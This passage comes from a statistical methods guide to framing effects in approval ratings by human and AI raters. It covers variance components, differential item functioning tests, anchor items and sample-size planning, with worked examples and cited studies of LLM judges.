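A researcher who asks whether one particular wording wins more approval than another should treat the frames as fixed, because anyone repeating the study would use the same two wordings. The answer is the average gap, with an interval that allows for the choice of raters and items. In the example, its squared standard error is

25/50 + 16/20 + (40 + 144)/1,000 = 1.48

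The standard error is therefore about 1.2 points, and the 95% interval for the 3-point shift runs from about 0.6 to 5.4. Treating the 1,000 gaps as independent would give a much narrower interval, from 2.1 to 3.9, because it ignores that other raters or items might respond differently. A later section covers how to use the components to predict the precision of a larger study.

A researcher who asks how much wording matters in general needs a sample of wordings and should treat the frames as random. The frame component is then the variance of the wordings' average effects. If those effects have an SD of 4 points, the differences between randomly chosen pairs of wordings have an SD of 4 × √2, or about 5.7 points.

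The precision of the estimated SD across wordings depends mainly on the number of wordings. With three, the 95% interval would run from about half the estimate to six times the estimate, even with unlimited raters and items. With ten, it would run from about 0.7 to 1.8 times the estimate. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* reports that a design with three phrasings recovered the correct variance on average over 200 simulated studies, but the average can be right even if most individual studies are far off.

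Researchers also have to say what population the wordings represent. Similarly, in Brennan's teaching example, the investigator decides which essay topics and graders are acceptable, and someone else may reasonably want a different set. Two frames chosen because they seem likely to push raters in opposite directions aren't a random sample, so comparing them reveals little about the effect of ordinary rewording.

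### An example from AI annotation

*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) applies generalizability theory to AI models that label content. In one test, three AI judges decided whether each of 141 AI answers was safe. Each judge was run with five wordings of the instructions at three temperatures, with eight repeats of each combination. This produced 50,760 verdicts for about $12. Messing treated the answers and wordings as random samples, and the judges and temperatures as fixed choices.

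The table shows two ways of dividing the random variation in single verdicts. The linear analysis uses the verdicts coded as 0 or 1, and the logistic analysis uses the log-odds of a "safe" verdict.

| Source | Linear | Logistic |
|---|---|---|
| Judges disagree about particular items | 44.2% | 87.0% |
| Residual | 28.5% | 1.8% |
| Items differ within a hazard category | 17.9% | 7.2% |
| Hazard categories differ | 4.2% | 0.0% |
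| Wording affects particular items | 4.0% | 2.8% |
| Everything else | 1.2% | 1.2% |

Disagreement between judges over particular items is the largest source of variance in both analyses, but its share nearly doubles on the logistic scale. About 94% of verdicts were "safe", and when a probability is that close to 1, a small change in it is a large change in log-odds. The ranking of the sources is therefore more trustworthy than the exact percentages. Yes-or-no AI verdicts need a further correction, which the section on AI raters explains.

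Wording had a small effect, mainly on particular items, but the 4% estimate may be too low. The model in the April 2026 version of the study has no term for how a particular judge reacts to a particular wording of a particular item, so that effect goes into the residual, although eight repeats would have been enough to separate it. The wordings were also mostly AI-written paraphrases, which may resemble one another more than instructions written by different people. Messing therefore describes the estimates of wording effects as a lower bound.

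Changes in format can have much larger effects than paraphrases. Lin (2026), in *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient*, had 11 AI models rate 189 interviews using many combinations of instructions and answer formats. In some versions, A meant "not at all" and D meant "nearly every day", and in others the order was reversed. Reversing the letters changed the share of people a model flagged for depression by a median of 21 percentage points, and by as much as 85. Messing's small wording effect is therefore an estimate for close paraphrases, not for changes in presentation generally.

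The variance components also depend on the rating method. Messing had three AI judges assess the political leanings of AI answers in two ways. When they rated answers on a five-point scale, differences between items within a category accounted for 72% of the variance. When they compared answers in pairs, the largest sources were residual noise (31%), disagreement over particular items (30%) and overall differences between judges (21%). The questions also differed between the two versions, so the rating method may not explain the whole change.

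Even a small overall wording effect can matter in a large study. Messing ran simulated evaluations with moderate effects of wording, judge and temperature, and calculated ordinary 95% intervals from a single combination of the three. The intervals contained the true value 45% of the time with 20 items but only 5% of the time with 2,000, because the extra items narrowed the intervals without moving them closer to the true value.

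Averaging over more wordings and judges would help with this problem, but not with errors they all share. In *Knowledge without Wisdom*, Hardy and Kim (2026) asked 16 AI models to rate the teaching in mathematics lessons and compared the ratings with how much the teachers' students learned. The choice of model and prompt reliably explained only 15% of the variance in the size of the errors, and the models' ratings agreed more with one another than with human experts' ratings.

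## Finding which items respond to the frame

The item-by-frame variance component measures how unevenly a frame affects the items, but not which items it affects. Exam developers have long worked on a similar problem, finding questions that put one group at a disadvantage, and their methods need little change for approval data.

If women do worse than men on a math question, they may know less of the math it tests, or something else about the question may be lowering their scores. To find out, test developers compare women and men of equal ability. Differential item functioning (DIF) occurs when equally able people from different groups perform differently on the same question. According to Zieky's *A DIF Primer* (2003), Educational Testing Service, a large American test developer, usually matches people by their test scores. A question with DIF can still be fair. In Zieky's example, women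 may find a question about breast cancer easier than equally able men do, but the question is fair on a nursing exam if every nurse should know the answer.

In a framing test, the frame takes the place of the group, and general willingness to approve takes the place of ability. An item shows DIF if raters who are equally willing to approve judge it differently under A and B. Unlike exam developers, who can't assign people to groups, a framing researcher can assign frames at random. Raters who see A and raters who see B are then equally willing to approve on average, so comparing their approval rates is fair. Matching raters on willingness is still useful because it shows whether strict and lenient raters respond differently to the frame, and whether an item shifts more than the others.

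### The Mantel-Haenszel odds ratio

Nathan Mantel and William Haenszel published this method in 1959 for studies of disease. Suppose that 400 raters judge one item, half of them in each frame. Their answers to other items divide them into a high-approval group and a low-approval group:

| Raters | Approve under A | Reject under A | Approve under B | Reject under B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-approval | 80 | 20 | 60 | 40 |
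| Low-approval | 40 | 60 | 22 | 78 |

The odds of approval are the number of approvals divided by the number of rejections. In the high-approval group, they are 4 under A and 1.5 under B, which gives an odds ratio of 2.7. In the low-approval group, the odds ratio is 2.4. The Mantel-Haenszel formula combines the groups, with n as the number of raters in each:

odds ratio = Σ(A approvals × B rejections / n) / Σ(A rejections × B approvals / n)

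Here the numerator is 80 × 40 / 200 + 40 × 78 / 200 = 31.6, and the denominator is 20 × 60 / 200 + 60 × 22 / 200 = 12.6, so the common odds ratio is about 2.5.

To test the result, the analyst calculates how many approvals A would get if the frame made no difference. In the high-approval group, 140 of 200 raters approve, so A should get 70 approvals but gets 80. In the low-approval group, it should get 31 but gets 40. The total excess is 19. Chance would typically produce a gap of about 4.6, and would produce a gap of 19 less than once in 10,000 trials.

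Odds ratios are awkward to compare because those favoring A can be any number above 1, while those favoring B all lie between 0 and 1. ETS therefore converts them to its delta scale:

delta = −2.35 × ln(odds ratio)

An odds ratio of 2.5 gives a delta of about −2.2, and the minus sign means that the item does worse under B. Zieky gives the rules that ETS uses to classify questions:

| Category | Size of delta, ignoring the sign |
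|---|---|
| A, little or no DIF | Below 1.0, or not significantly different from zero |
| B, small to moderate DIF | Everything between A and C |
| C, the most DIF | At least 1.5, and significantly above 1.0 |

The example belongs in category C because the 95% interval for the size of its delta runs from about 1.1 to 3.2. If half of raters approve of an item in one frame, a delta of 1.0 corresponds to about 60% approval in the other frame, and a delta of 1.5 corresponds to about 65%.

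Zwick (2012) found in *A Review of ETS Differential Item Functioning Assessment Procedures* that the strict threshold for category C often misses DIF even in large samples. An item with a true delta of exactly 1.5 will get an estimate below 1.5 about half the time, regardless of the number of raters. A framing study should therefore report each item's delta and interval as well as its category.

### Logistic regression

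The Mantel-Haenszel method tests for a shift in the same direction at every level of approval. Suppose frame B polarizes raters, raising approval from 70% to 85% in the high-approval group and lowering it from 30% to 15% in the low-approval group. With 100 raters in each group and frame, the common odds ratio is exactly 1, even though the frame moves approval by 15 points in both groups. *A comparison of logistic regression and Mantel-Haenszel procedures* (1993) notes that the older method was not designed for effects that vary this way, and tests logistic regression as a more general alternative.

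Briggs, in *Differential Item Functioning*, sets out the procedure as three models, which the analyst fits to each item in turn. Let t be the rater's general approval, and let f be 0 for frame A and 1 for frame B:

1. log-odds of approval = b₀ + b₁t
2. log-odds of approval = b₀ + b₁t + b₂f
3. log-odds of approval = b₀ + b₁t + b₂f + b₃tf

If model 2 fits better than model 1, the frame shifts approval by a constant amount (uniform DIF). If model 3 fits better than model 2, the shift varies with the rater's general approval (non-uniform DIF). Both comparisons use twice the difference in log-likelihood, with the usual 5% cutoff of 3.84. The polarizing frame scores zero on the test for a constant shift and 13.1 on the test for a varying one. In the earlier example, b₂ is about −0.92 (−ln 2.5) and b₃ is close to zero.

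Briggs applies the method to a 31-question math test taken by 755 female and 745 male students. On question 20, 16% of the female students and 28% of the male students answered correctly. Adding gender to the model improved the fit by 18.5, while letting the effect of gender vary with ability improved the fit by only 0.002. The female students' disadvantage in log-odds was therefore about the same for weak and strong students.

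A confusing frame can also produce DIF. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that the error rate is 5% under A and 20% under B. Approval then falls from 86% under A to 74% under B for an item that 90% of raters truly approve of, and rises from 14% to 26% for one that 10% truly approve of. If the flagged items all move toward 50%, the analyst should check the exact repeats before concluding that B changes raters' opinions.

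### The many-facet Rasch model

Logistic regression handles one item at a time. The many-facet Rasch model, which John Michael Linacre introduced in 1989, estimates all the raters, items and frames together. A facet is anything that systematically influences a rating. With the same letters as the basic additive model, the version for framing is

log[P(k) / P(k − 1)] = M(i) + L(r) + F(f) + IF(i,f) − τ(k)

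The left side is the log-odds that a rater gives rating k rather than k − 1. It rises with the item's merit M, the rater's leniency L and the frame's overall effect F. The threshold τ is how hard it is to reach rating k, and IF is the frame's extra effect on one item. For a yes-or-no verdict, there is only one threshold, and the left side is the log-odds of approval.

Suppose F is zero for frame A and −0.5 for frame B, and IF is −0.42 for one item under B. That item's log-odds fall by 0.92, which matches the Mantel-Haenszel example. Another item with an IF of +0.5 would not move, because the two effects cancel. An analyst who tested only the IF terms would flag this second item because it did not shift with the others. The report for each item should therefore give the total, F + IF, as well as IF.

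With many items, the analyst can treat the IF terms as random draws and estimate their spread. Gilbert, Hieronymus and colleagues (2024), in *Item-Level Heterogeneous Treatment Effects of Selective Serotonin Reuptake Inhibitors (SSRIs) on Depression*, did this with a drug in place of the frame. They analyzed 5,313 patients from 24 randomized trials that used a 17-item depression scale. The drugs reduced depression on average, but the standard deviation of the effects across items was nearly as large as the average effect. In simulations, ignoring these differences made standard errors up to 50% too small.

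Gilbert and colleagues also show that when a frame affects some items more than others, raters can seem to differ in susceptibility when they don't. Suppose frame B lowers approval mainly for popular items. Lenient raters approve of these items so firmly that few change their verdict, but strict raters are closer to undecided and change more often. The strict raters' total approvals therefore fall further, and they look more susceptible to framing, even though the frame shifts each item's log-odds of approval equally for everyone. Detecting this requires analyzing individual items.

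The Rasch model makes strong assumptions about raters. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) points out that even extended versions often assume that raters are equally consistent, or that their severity stays the same throughout a session. The recommended layout balances the order of the frames, which already guards against raters becoming stricter as they go.

### When every item shifts

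Matching by total score fails when a frame affects every item equally. If a rater who would approve 14 of 20 items under A approves only 10 under B, matching pairs this rater with a stricter rater who approves 10 under A. Under the Rasch model, both are equally likely to approve any given item, so the analysis flags no items, although the frame has lowered approval of each by about 20 percentage points.

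Chen, Li and colleagues (2021), in *DIF Statistical Inference without Knowing Anchoring Items*, state the problem formally. Let β be the difference between two groups in the average of the underlying trait, and γ(j) the DIF of item j. If a(j) is how strongly the item depends on the trait, then for any number c, replacing

β with β + c, and γ(j) with γ(j) − a(j)c for every item

leaves the predicted answers unchanged. The data therefore can't show whether people in one group have less of the trait or whether every item works against them.

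The result is even more misleading when a frame affects most items but not all. Suppose frame B lowers the log-odds of approval by 1.0 on 15 of 20 items and does not change the other five. The average fall is 0.75, and matching by total score removes roughly that amount from every item. The 15 affected items then seem to fall by only 0.25, a delta of −0.6, which puts them in category A. The five unaffected items seem to rise by 0.75, a delta of 1.8, which is large enough for category C, so the analysis flags them instead of the 15 that changed.

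#### Anchor items

The solution is to match raters on anchor items, which the frame can't have affected. Every rater should see these in the same neutral wording, preferably before any framed items. Later anchors are riskier because a persuasive frame might influence how a rater judges the items that follow it. With unaffected anchors, the 15 items show their full drop of 1.0 and the other five show none.

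The anchors should also resemble the framed items in content. Zieky describes a math test that is mostly algebra. Matching people by total score on this test matches them on algebra, so a fair geometry question can show DIF. Similarly, a rater who is generous about medical chatbots may be strict about violent content, and no single approval score will capture both attitudes.

AI answers are a poor substitute for human ones when researchers pilot their anchors. In *Can Large Language Model–Generated Responses Support Assessment Development?*, Song and Hong (2026) compared 6,245 Korean adults with 1,300 AI-simulated people on 14 questions about digital skills. Humans chose the lowest answer 14–22% of the time, depending on the type of device, but the AI did so less than 0.5% of the time. Researchers who ran a pilot with these AI answers would learn little about how strict raters respond.

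#### Purification

When no trustworthy anchors are available, or some items in the matching score turn out to show DIF, the analyst can try to remove the affected items through purification. The analyst runs a preliminary DIF analysis, drops the flagged items from the score, matches raters again and retests every item. This can continue until the same items are flagged twice in a row. The program lordif, which Briggs describes, keeps the flagged items but estimates them separately for each group, and uses the unflagged items to put both groups on the same scale.

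Purification works only if most items are unaffected. In the example with 15 affected items, it would drop the five unaffected ones and make the mistake worse. Chen and colleagues propose another method without anchors, which chooses the explanation with the smallest total DIF. If all items depend equally on the trait, this method is sure to work when more than half have no DIF. But a wording change that applies to every item could easily affect most of them, so a framing study shouldn't rely on either method when it could include unframed anchors.

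Even when most items are unaffected, purification doesn't always help. Zwick found that purification improves detection when DIF mostly favors one group, but can reduce detection when DIF is balanced between the two. She recommends purification when nothing is known about the likely pattern.

### Repeated answers and many tests

Like McNemar's test, the standard Mantel-Haenszel test treats verdicts as independent, so exact repeats can inflate its χ². If 400 raters produce a χ² of 2.0 and all of them then repeat their answers, counting all 800 verdicts doubles χ² to 4.0. That result is significant, even though the repeats added no information about the frame.

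One remedy is to treat each rater as a separate group. If each rater gives one verdict per frame, the odds ratio is the number who approve only under A divided by the number who approve only under B, and the test becomes McNemar's. For the 500 raters in the section on yes-or-no approvals, the ratio is 87 / 51, or 1.7. This measures the item's total shift, including any shift it shares with other items. A mixed-effects logistic model can estimate the shared and item-specific parts separately, but it needs a term for each rater's opinion of each item, or it will treat exact repeats as independent evidence.

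None of these methods will detect opposite changes that cancel out, unless the direction of the changes depends on how approving raters generally are. Excess switching can reveal these changes if it is calculated for each item from that item's exact repeats.

Testing many items also produces false alarms. Suppose a study tests 200 items, 10 of which respond to the frame, and the test detects 80% of real effects. At the 5% significance level, it will flag about eight of those 10 items and nine or ten of the other 190, so more than half of the flags will be wrong. *Investigating Assessment Conditions Potentially Associated with Differential Item Functioning* gives a similar warning about exams in which only about 5% of questions are flagged, and adds that stricter thresholds would miss more real cases.

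The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure limits the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of flags that are false. To keep this rate at 5% across m items, the analyst ranks the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the kth p-value is at most 0.05k/m, and flags the first k items. On Briggs's math test, eight of the 31 questions have p-values below 0.05, but the procedure flags only four. The fifth-smallest p-value is 0.0126, above its limit of 5 × 0.05 / 31, or 0.008.

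Retesting the flagged items on new raters is a good further check. In the study of 200 items, a second test would flag six or seven of the real cases again, but on average less than one of the false ones. It would also give a less biased estimate of each effect, since chance often inflates the apparent effect of items that just pass a threshold.

### Recent studies of human and AI raters

No recent Rasch analysis of human or AI raters seems to have tested individual items with frame as the grouping variable. The closest is *Rating the Raters* (2026), in which Sachdeva and Boudol asked nine AI models ten questions about each of a set of social media comments, such as whether it was insulting or called for violence. They placed the models on a scale that earlier researchers had built from human ratings, and found that all nine rated comments as hateful more readily than the median human did.

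The models were also harsher or more lenient on some questions than their general severity would predict. The difference was significant for 30 of the 90 combinations of model and question. Chance alone would produce about five at the 5% level, or nine at the 10% level that the study also marks. The models applied the label "hate speech" more readily than expected, but were generally more reluctant to say that a comment was dehumanizing or called for violence or genocide. When a comment told an immigrant to learn the language, 65% of humans called it dehumanizing, compared with 22% of the AI raters.

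Sachdeva and Boudol then reversed the order of the questions, which changes the frame but not the content. Most models became stricter, and the change was significant for four of the nine. For those four, the odds of giving the more hateful of two neighboring answers were 1.3 to 1.8 times higher in the original order. But the analysis gave each model a single severity value per order, so it can't show whether the reversal affected all the questions or only a few. Adding a question-by-order term would distinguish these cases. Exact repeats would also help, since each model judged each comment only once per order.

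Items that cause trouble for people also may not cause trouble for AI raters. Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, fitted separate Rasch models to eight human raters and 17 AI models that scored 1,600 news summaries on four criteria. The two groups' estimates of overall summary quality correlated at 0.37. Cong and colleagues also measured how far each group's ratings strayed from its Rasch model's predictions for each summary and criterion. These deviations correlated at only 0.15 between humans and AI. Random noise probably lowered this correlation, but the groups also differed systematically, with AI ratings straying more on factual consistency and human ratings more on coherence.

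Other studies of AI have compared versions of the same item, but without a Rasch analysis of approvals by frame. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, grouped about 100 AI models' answers to translated exam questions by language. They used the quarter of questions whose difficulty rank varied least between languages as anchors. Some of the 250 math questions kept almost the same rank in all 11 languages, while the ranks of others had standard deviations of up to 92 places. They concluded that the instability came from particular questions, not from whole languages. However, their data are right and wrong answers rather than approvals, and a translation can change a question's difficulty in ways that a rewording would not.

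*Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026) compares Chinese and English answers to each questionnaire item, but says that its tests aren't conventional tests of differential item functioning because they don't adjust for an underlying trait. In *The Unsampled Truth*, Schwager, Hau and colleagues (2026) gave personality questionnaires to 13 small AI models, using five equivalent versions of each part of the prompt. In most models, changing the task instructions or the answer symbols moved the answers more than paraphrasing the item itself. Answers to an item can therefore change a lot with presentation even if the item's own text stays the same.

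Survey researchers have used wording as the grouping variable with human respondents. Harel, Seaman and colleagues (2022) randomly assigned direct or indirect questions to 8,426 young people in Kenya and Pakistan. Using DIF and regression analyses, they found that the wording changed how the answers should be scored. But indirect questions usually ask what other people think or do, so the two versions may differ in substance. Zeng, Jeon and Wen (2024), in *How does item wording affect participants' responses in Likert scale?*, compared positive and negative wordings of 20 statements about student burnout, which independent judges had rated as very similar in meaning. The positive wordings distinguished better between students with different levels of burnout, which is a kind of non-uniform effect. But the students chose which version to answer, and the researchers didn't run a formal DIF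 test.

A question's context can also serve as the grouping variable. *The EORTC QLQ-F17 as a shortened version of the EORTC QLQ-C30* reports a randomized trial in which cancer patients answered the same questions about daily functioning in a full questionnaire and in a shorter one without the symptom questions. The DIF analysis flagged five questions, including "Did you worry?", but the questionnaire version explained less than 1% of the variation in answers to any of them.

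## How many raters, items and repeats are needed

Planning a framing study takes four steps: choose the smallest shift that matters, estimate noise from a pilot with exact repeats, calculate the sample size, and check the plan by simulation. The usual goal is 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting a true shift of the chosen size at the 5% significance level.

### Choosing the smallest shift that matters

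Under guidelines from Wharton (2021), an American business school, researchers should decide the smallest effect that matters before they collect data. That minimum should depend on the effect's consequences. If a company launches a feature only when 60% of raters approve of it, and its proposals usually get about 65%, a wording that moves approval by five points can reverse a decision. A developer training a reward model could instead base the minimum on the largest score error it would tolerate.

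A common alternative is to plan around the average effect in earlier studies. The psychologist Lakens warns that researchers never know the true effect size and that the published literature is biased. Research on moral framing shows how much this can matter. *Valence framing effects on moral judgments* (McDonald, Graves and colleagues, 2021) combined 146 experiments in which 49,564 people judged moral problems described in terms of either their good or their bad outcomes, such as lives saved or lives lost. It measured the effect with Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation (SD) of individual answers.

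In experiments that showed each person one frame, d averaged 0.50. But small studies with weak effects seemed to be missing from the literature, and many results were right at the threshold of significance. A correction that fills in the apparently missing studies lowered d to 0.22.

If two groups of raters each see one frame, the number needed per group is

n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

where 1.96 corresponds to the 5% significance level and 0.84 to 80% power. An effect of 0.50 requires about 63 raters per group, while 0.22 requires about 324. A researcher who recruited 63 per group would have only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of 0.22.

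The corrected figure is uncertain too. Small studies may find larger effects for other reasons, such as stronger frames, in which case the correction is too large. The uncorrected effects also varied so much between experiments that the true effect in a new one could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.1 to 1.1. Even an unbiased average would therefore be a poor guide to any one study.

McDonald and colleagues found an average d of 0.67 in experiments with both-frames designs, but warn against comparing it with 0.50 because the calculation divides by the SD of each person's gap between frames. If a frame moves ratings by 10 points, individual ratings have an SD of 20, and gaps have an SD of 15, the same shift gives a d of 0.50 when divided by the SD of ratings and 0.67 when divided by the SD of gaps. Stating the minimum shift in points of approval avoids this confusion.

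### One yes-or-no item

For a single item that every rater judges once in each frame, the sample depends on the cross-frame switch rate, c, and the observed net shift, δ:

n = [1.96√c + 0.84√(c − δ²)]² / δ²

R. J. Connor published this formula in 1987, and online tools such as the *McNemar's Test Sample Size Calculator* use it. Lachin compared several formulas with exact calculations in *Power and sample size evaluation for the McNemar test* and found that this one is fairly accurate, though it usually slightly overestimates the number of raters needed.

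In the running example, a 10% error rate nearly triples the number of raters needed, from about 143 to about 415. The errors raise c from 15% to 27.6% and lower δ from 9 points to 7.2.

The pilot provides an estimate of rater noise. Suppose the smallest true net shift that matters is 9 points and raters disagree with themselves on 18% of exact repeats (w = 0.18). Rater errors multiply the shift by √(1 − 2w), or 0.8, which reduces it to 7.2 points. The switch rate is w + q(1 − 2w), where q is the share of raters whose opinions depend on the frame. This share must be at least 9% to produce a 9-point shift, but it can be much larger if some raters move in the opposite direction. The required sample size is about 357 if q is 9%, 415 if it is 15%, and 561 if it is 30%.

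A small pilot gives only a rough estimate of w. If nine of 50 raters change their answer on an exact repeat, w is 18%, but its 95% interval runs from about 10% to 31%. With q at 15%, the required sample ranges from about 264 to 934 raters across that interval. If the main study will use several items, the pilot should repeat several of them, and the researcher should plan for a higher w than the best estimate. The researcher can also safely recalculate w partway through the main study and adjust the sample, as long as they look only at exact repeats, which contain no information about the direction of the frame effect.

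The choice of test also affects the required sample size. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* averaged the requirements over 15 scenarios with a 25-point difference and 80% power. The ordinary test needed 42 pairs, the mid-p version 43 and the exact version 49. Dropout also increases the number of raters to recruit, especially if the four rounds take place on different days. NIVEDI's *Sample Size Calculator*, from an Indian research institute, divides the required sample by the share of participants expected to finish. With 20% dropout, a researcher who needs 415 raters should recruit 519.

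Repeats reduce the number of raters needed, because averaging a rater's answers within each frame removes some of the noise. With two answers per frame, the running example needs about 274 raters instead of 415. With four it needs about 206, but no number of repeats would bring it below about 138, because raters still differ in how the frame affects them. The total number of answers rises from 830 to about 1,100 with two answers per frame and about 1,650 with four, so repeats save money only when recruiting a rater costs much more than asking another question.

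The repeats can also reveal excess switching, and detecting it takes fewer raters here than detecting the net shift. With two answers per frame, fewer than 100 raters should give an 80% chance that the interval for q excludes zero, even if opposite changes cancel in the net shift.

### Many items and the floor they set

Adding up verdicts across items can make a study look larger than it is. *The paired A–Not A design within signal detection theory*, a guide to experiments in which people judge two matched stimuli one at a time, defines the effective sample size as the number of participants times the number of pairs each one judges. By that count, 21 raters judging 20 items supply 420 pairs, just over the 415 needed above. But if one rater's gaps on different items correlate at only 0.1, those pairs carry about as much information on the net shift as 145 independent ones.

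Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2017), in *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor*, give formulas for studies that sample both raters and items. When every rater sees every item in both frames, their formula can be written in terms of the gaps between frames and extended to repeated ratings:

variance of the average gap = V(rater)/N + V(item)/K + [V(three-way) + 2s²/R] / (NK)

N is the number of raters, K the number of items, R the number of ratings per frame, and s the noise in one rating. Each V is a variance component of the gaps, and a pilot with repeats can estimate them all. For the earlier slider example, with 50 raters, 20 items and two ratings per frame, the formula gives a standard error of about 1.2 points, the same as before.

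The smallest shift that the study can detect with 80% power is 2.8 (1.96 + 0.84) times the standard error. In the example this is 3.4 points, so a study of that size has only about a two in three chance of detecting the true shift of 3 points. Reaching 80% power would take about 99 raters with the same 20 items, or 31 items with the same 50 raters.

The middle term, V(item)/K, doesn't contain the number of raters, so adding raters can't reduce it. If a frame's effect varies across items with an SD of 6 points, the items in a nine-item study alone contribute a standard error of 6/√9, or 2 points. Even with a million raters, the study would have less than a one in three chance of detecting an average shift of 3 points. Reducing the items' contribution to the standard error to 1 point would take 36 items.

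Judd and colleagues observe that researchers often assume enough participants will guarantee adequate power. They cite a review of one field in which the average study had 80 participants but only 12 targets (the things participants respond to). They recommend adding to whichever sample is smaller when the variation among participants and the variation among targets are about equally large.

The floor applies only to conclusions about items in general. If a company wants to know only how a frame affects the nine policies it has, those policies are the whole population, so the middle term drops out. The company then can't generalize the result to other policies.

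Researchers can also use more items without giving raters extra work. Judd and colleagues suggest dividing raters into groups that each see a different set of items. If the 50 raters in the slider example form five groups of ten, and each group judges its own 20 items, the study covers 100 items with the same 4,000 ratings. The standard error falls from 1.2 points to 0.9. However, someone has to write 100 frame pairs, and only ten raters judge each pair.

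The effect of how answers are presented can vary widely between items. In *Same Words, Different Judgments* (Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly, 2026), 94 people used a 100-point slider to rate pairs of AI answers to 100 prompts. Some read the answers and others heard a synthetic voice read them. On average, the preference for one answer over the other differed by only 1.7 points between reading and listening, which could easily be chance. But the difference varied across prompts with an SD of 12.9 points. With 100 prompts, this variation alone gives a standard error of 1.3 points, so even with unlimited raters the experiment could not have reliably detected an average shift much below 3.6 points. A voice may add information that text lacks, so this isn't a pure framing effect, but the same calculation applies to framing effects.

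### Spending a fixed budget

The table compares ways to spend 4,000 ratings, using the variances from the slider example.

| Raters | Items | Ratings per frame | Standard error of the average shift | Shift detectable with 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 40 | 1 | 1.03 | 2.9 |
| 100 | 20 | 1 | 1.10 | 3.1 |
| 50 | 20 | 2 | 1.22 | 3.4 |
| 25 | 20 | 4 | 1.42 | 4.0 |

Repeats are the worst use of money for estimating the average shift. *Power, Dominance, and Constraint* likewise finds that adding people increases power more than adding trials per person. The size of this advantage depends on how much people differ in their response to the frame. If a frame moved everyone by the same amount on every item, a second rating from an existing rater would be as useful as a first rating from a new one.

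Adding raters shows whether a shift holds for other people, and adding items shows whether it holds for other content. Neither can replace repeats, which separate a reaction to the frame from ordinary inconsistency. Repeats are therefore necessary for estimating q or the three-way component, and they are even more important for reaching a conclusion about one particular rater.

A study that mainly aims to measure the average shift can repeat just a few items. Suppose 50 raters judge 36 items once in each frame, then judge four of them, chosen at random, once more in each frame. This also takes 4,000 ratings, and the standard error of the average shift is 1.06 points, only slightly larger than with no repeats. The 400 exact repeats give an estimate of the noise variance with a standard error of about 7%. The recommended layout, which repeats every item, is better for finding out which raters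 or items respond to the frame.

Finding the responsible items also takes more raters per item. If a researcher tests 20 yes-or-no items and divides the 5% significance level among them, the threshold for each becomes 0.25%. An item like the running example then needs about 790 raters instead of 415.

### Reliability and the limits of a single judge

Studies of preference data often report how many raters produce a reliable average. Broukhim and colleagues estimated that one person's rating of a written answer has a reliability of 0.24, meaning that about a quarter of its variance reflects differences between answers that raters agree on. For spoken answers the figure was 0.31. If r is the reliability of one rating, the reliability of an average of k ratings is

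kr / [1 + (k − 1)r]

Three or four raters bring reliability to 0.5, which Broukhim and colleagues call moderate. About nine bring it to 0.74 for text and 0.81 for audio. These numbers help a developer decide how many people should rate an answer before ranking it against others. They don't show how many raters are needed to detect a frame effect, since nine raters who all see the same wording can agree closely because of that wording.

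Reliability also depends on the number of raters, and extra items can't make up for having only one. In the slider example, the effect of a frame varies across raters with an SD of 5 points. A study that uses one rater to estimate the average effect across raters therefore has a standard error of at least 5 points, even with unlimited items.

Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, measured the same problem in benchmarks that use an AI judge to score other AI systems' answers. Nine judges scored about 40 systems on a scale from 0 to 5, judging each answer three times. Some judges consistently favored some systems, and this variation remains however many questions the benchmark contains. With one judge, reliability can't exceed

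V(system) / [V(system) + V(system-by-judge)]

On MT-Bench, a set of chatbot questions, the ceiling was 0.60, below the conventional target of 0.80. Reaching the target with 30 questions would have taken 25 judges. But the panel included an outdated model and a deliberately weak one. With only the six current models, the ceiling rose to 0.798 and five judges were enough. On the other three sets of questions, one current judge could pass 0.80. A ceiling must exist whenever judges favor different systems, but its height depends on which judges the researcher includes.

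Changing the question raised the ceiling more than adding judges did. When four judges chose the better of two answers instead of giving scores, the ceiling rose to 0.986. This test had only 11 systems, but the lower end of its interval, 0.934, was still above the ceilings from the nine-judge scoring. However, answer order had a strong effect, and a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first. Order is itself a frame, so a study that uses pairwise choices needs to balance it.

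Anand also calculated how large a difference between two systems must be to be distinguished from measurement error. With one judge and 30 questions, the thresholds ranged from 0.58 to 1.24 points. The median improvement in 60 published comparisons was only 0.28 points on the same scale, although many of those studies used other benchmarks with unknown thresholds. These thresholds are too low for planning a study because they equal 1.96 standard errors, and a study would detect a true difference of that size only about half the time. For 80% power, the MT-Bench threshold rises from 0.63 to 0.90.

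The results on repeats match those from the slider example. For budgets of 120, 360 and 1,080 judgments on MT-Bench, the best plan always had each judge score each answer once. As the budget grew, the ideal number of judges rose from four to ten and the number of questions from 30 to 108. AI judges disagree over particular systems, and human raters often disagree more. On a set of news summaries, this disagreement was 0.07 to 0.13 times as large as the real differences between systems for AI judges, compared with 0.34 for experts and 0.67 for crowd workers.

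### Showing that framing is negligible

A non-significant result doesn't show that framing is negligible. With 100 raters, the running example would produce a non-significant result about 72% of the time, even though 15% of raters give answers that depend on the frame.

An equivalence test takes a large shift as the null hypothesis, so the researcher needs evidence to conclude that the shift is small. The researcher chooses a margin, such as 3 points of observed approval, and tests two null hypotheses, that the shift toward A is at least 3 points and that the shift toward B is at least 3 points. If both are rejected at the 5% level, the researcher concludes that the shift is smaller than 3 points in either direction. This is the same as checking that the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between -3 and +3 points.

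If the true shift is zero, the number of raters for 80% power is

n = (1.645 + 1.28)² c / M²

where M is the margin. The 1.28 allows each of the two tests a 10% chance of failing. If the frame affects nobody and errors alone produce a switch rate of 18%, a 3-point margin requires about 1,700 raters. Halving the margin quadruples the sample. A small real shift also makes equivalence harder to prove, and if approval truly differs by 1 point, the study needs about 2,800 raters.

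To show that the average shift is within 2 points, the slider study would need a standard error of about 0.68. The frame's effect varies across items with an SD of 4 points, so reaching that standard error requires at least 35 items, even with unlimited raters.

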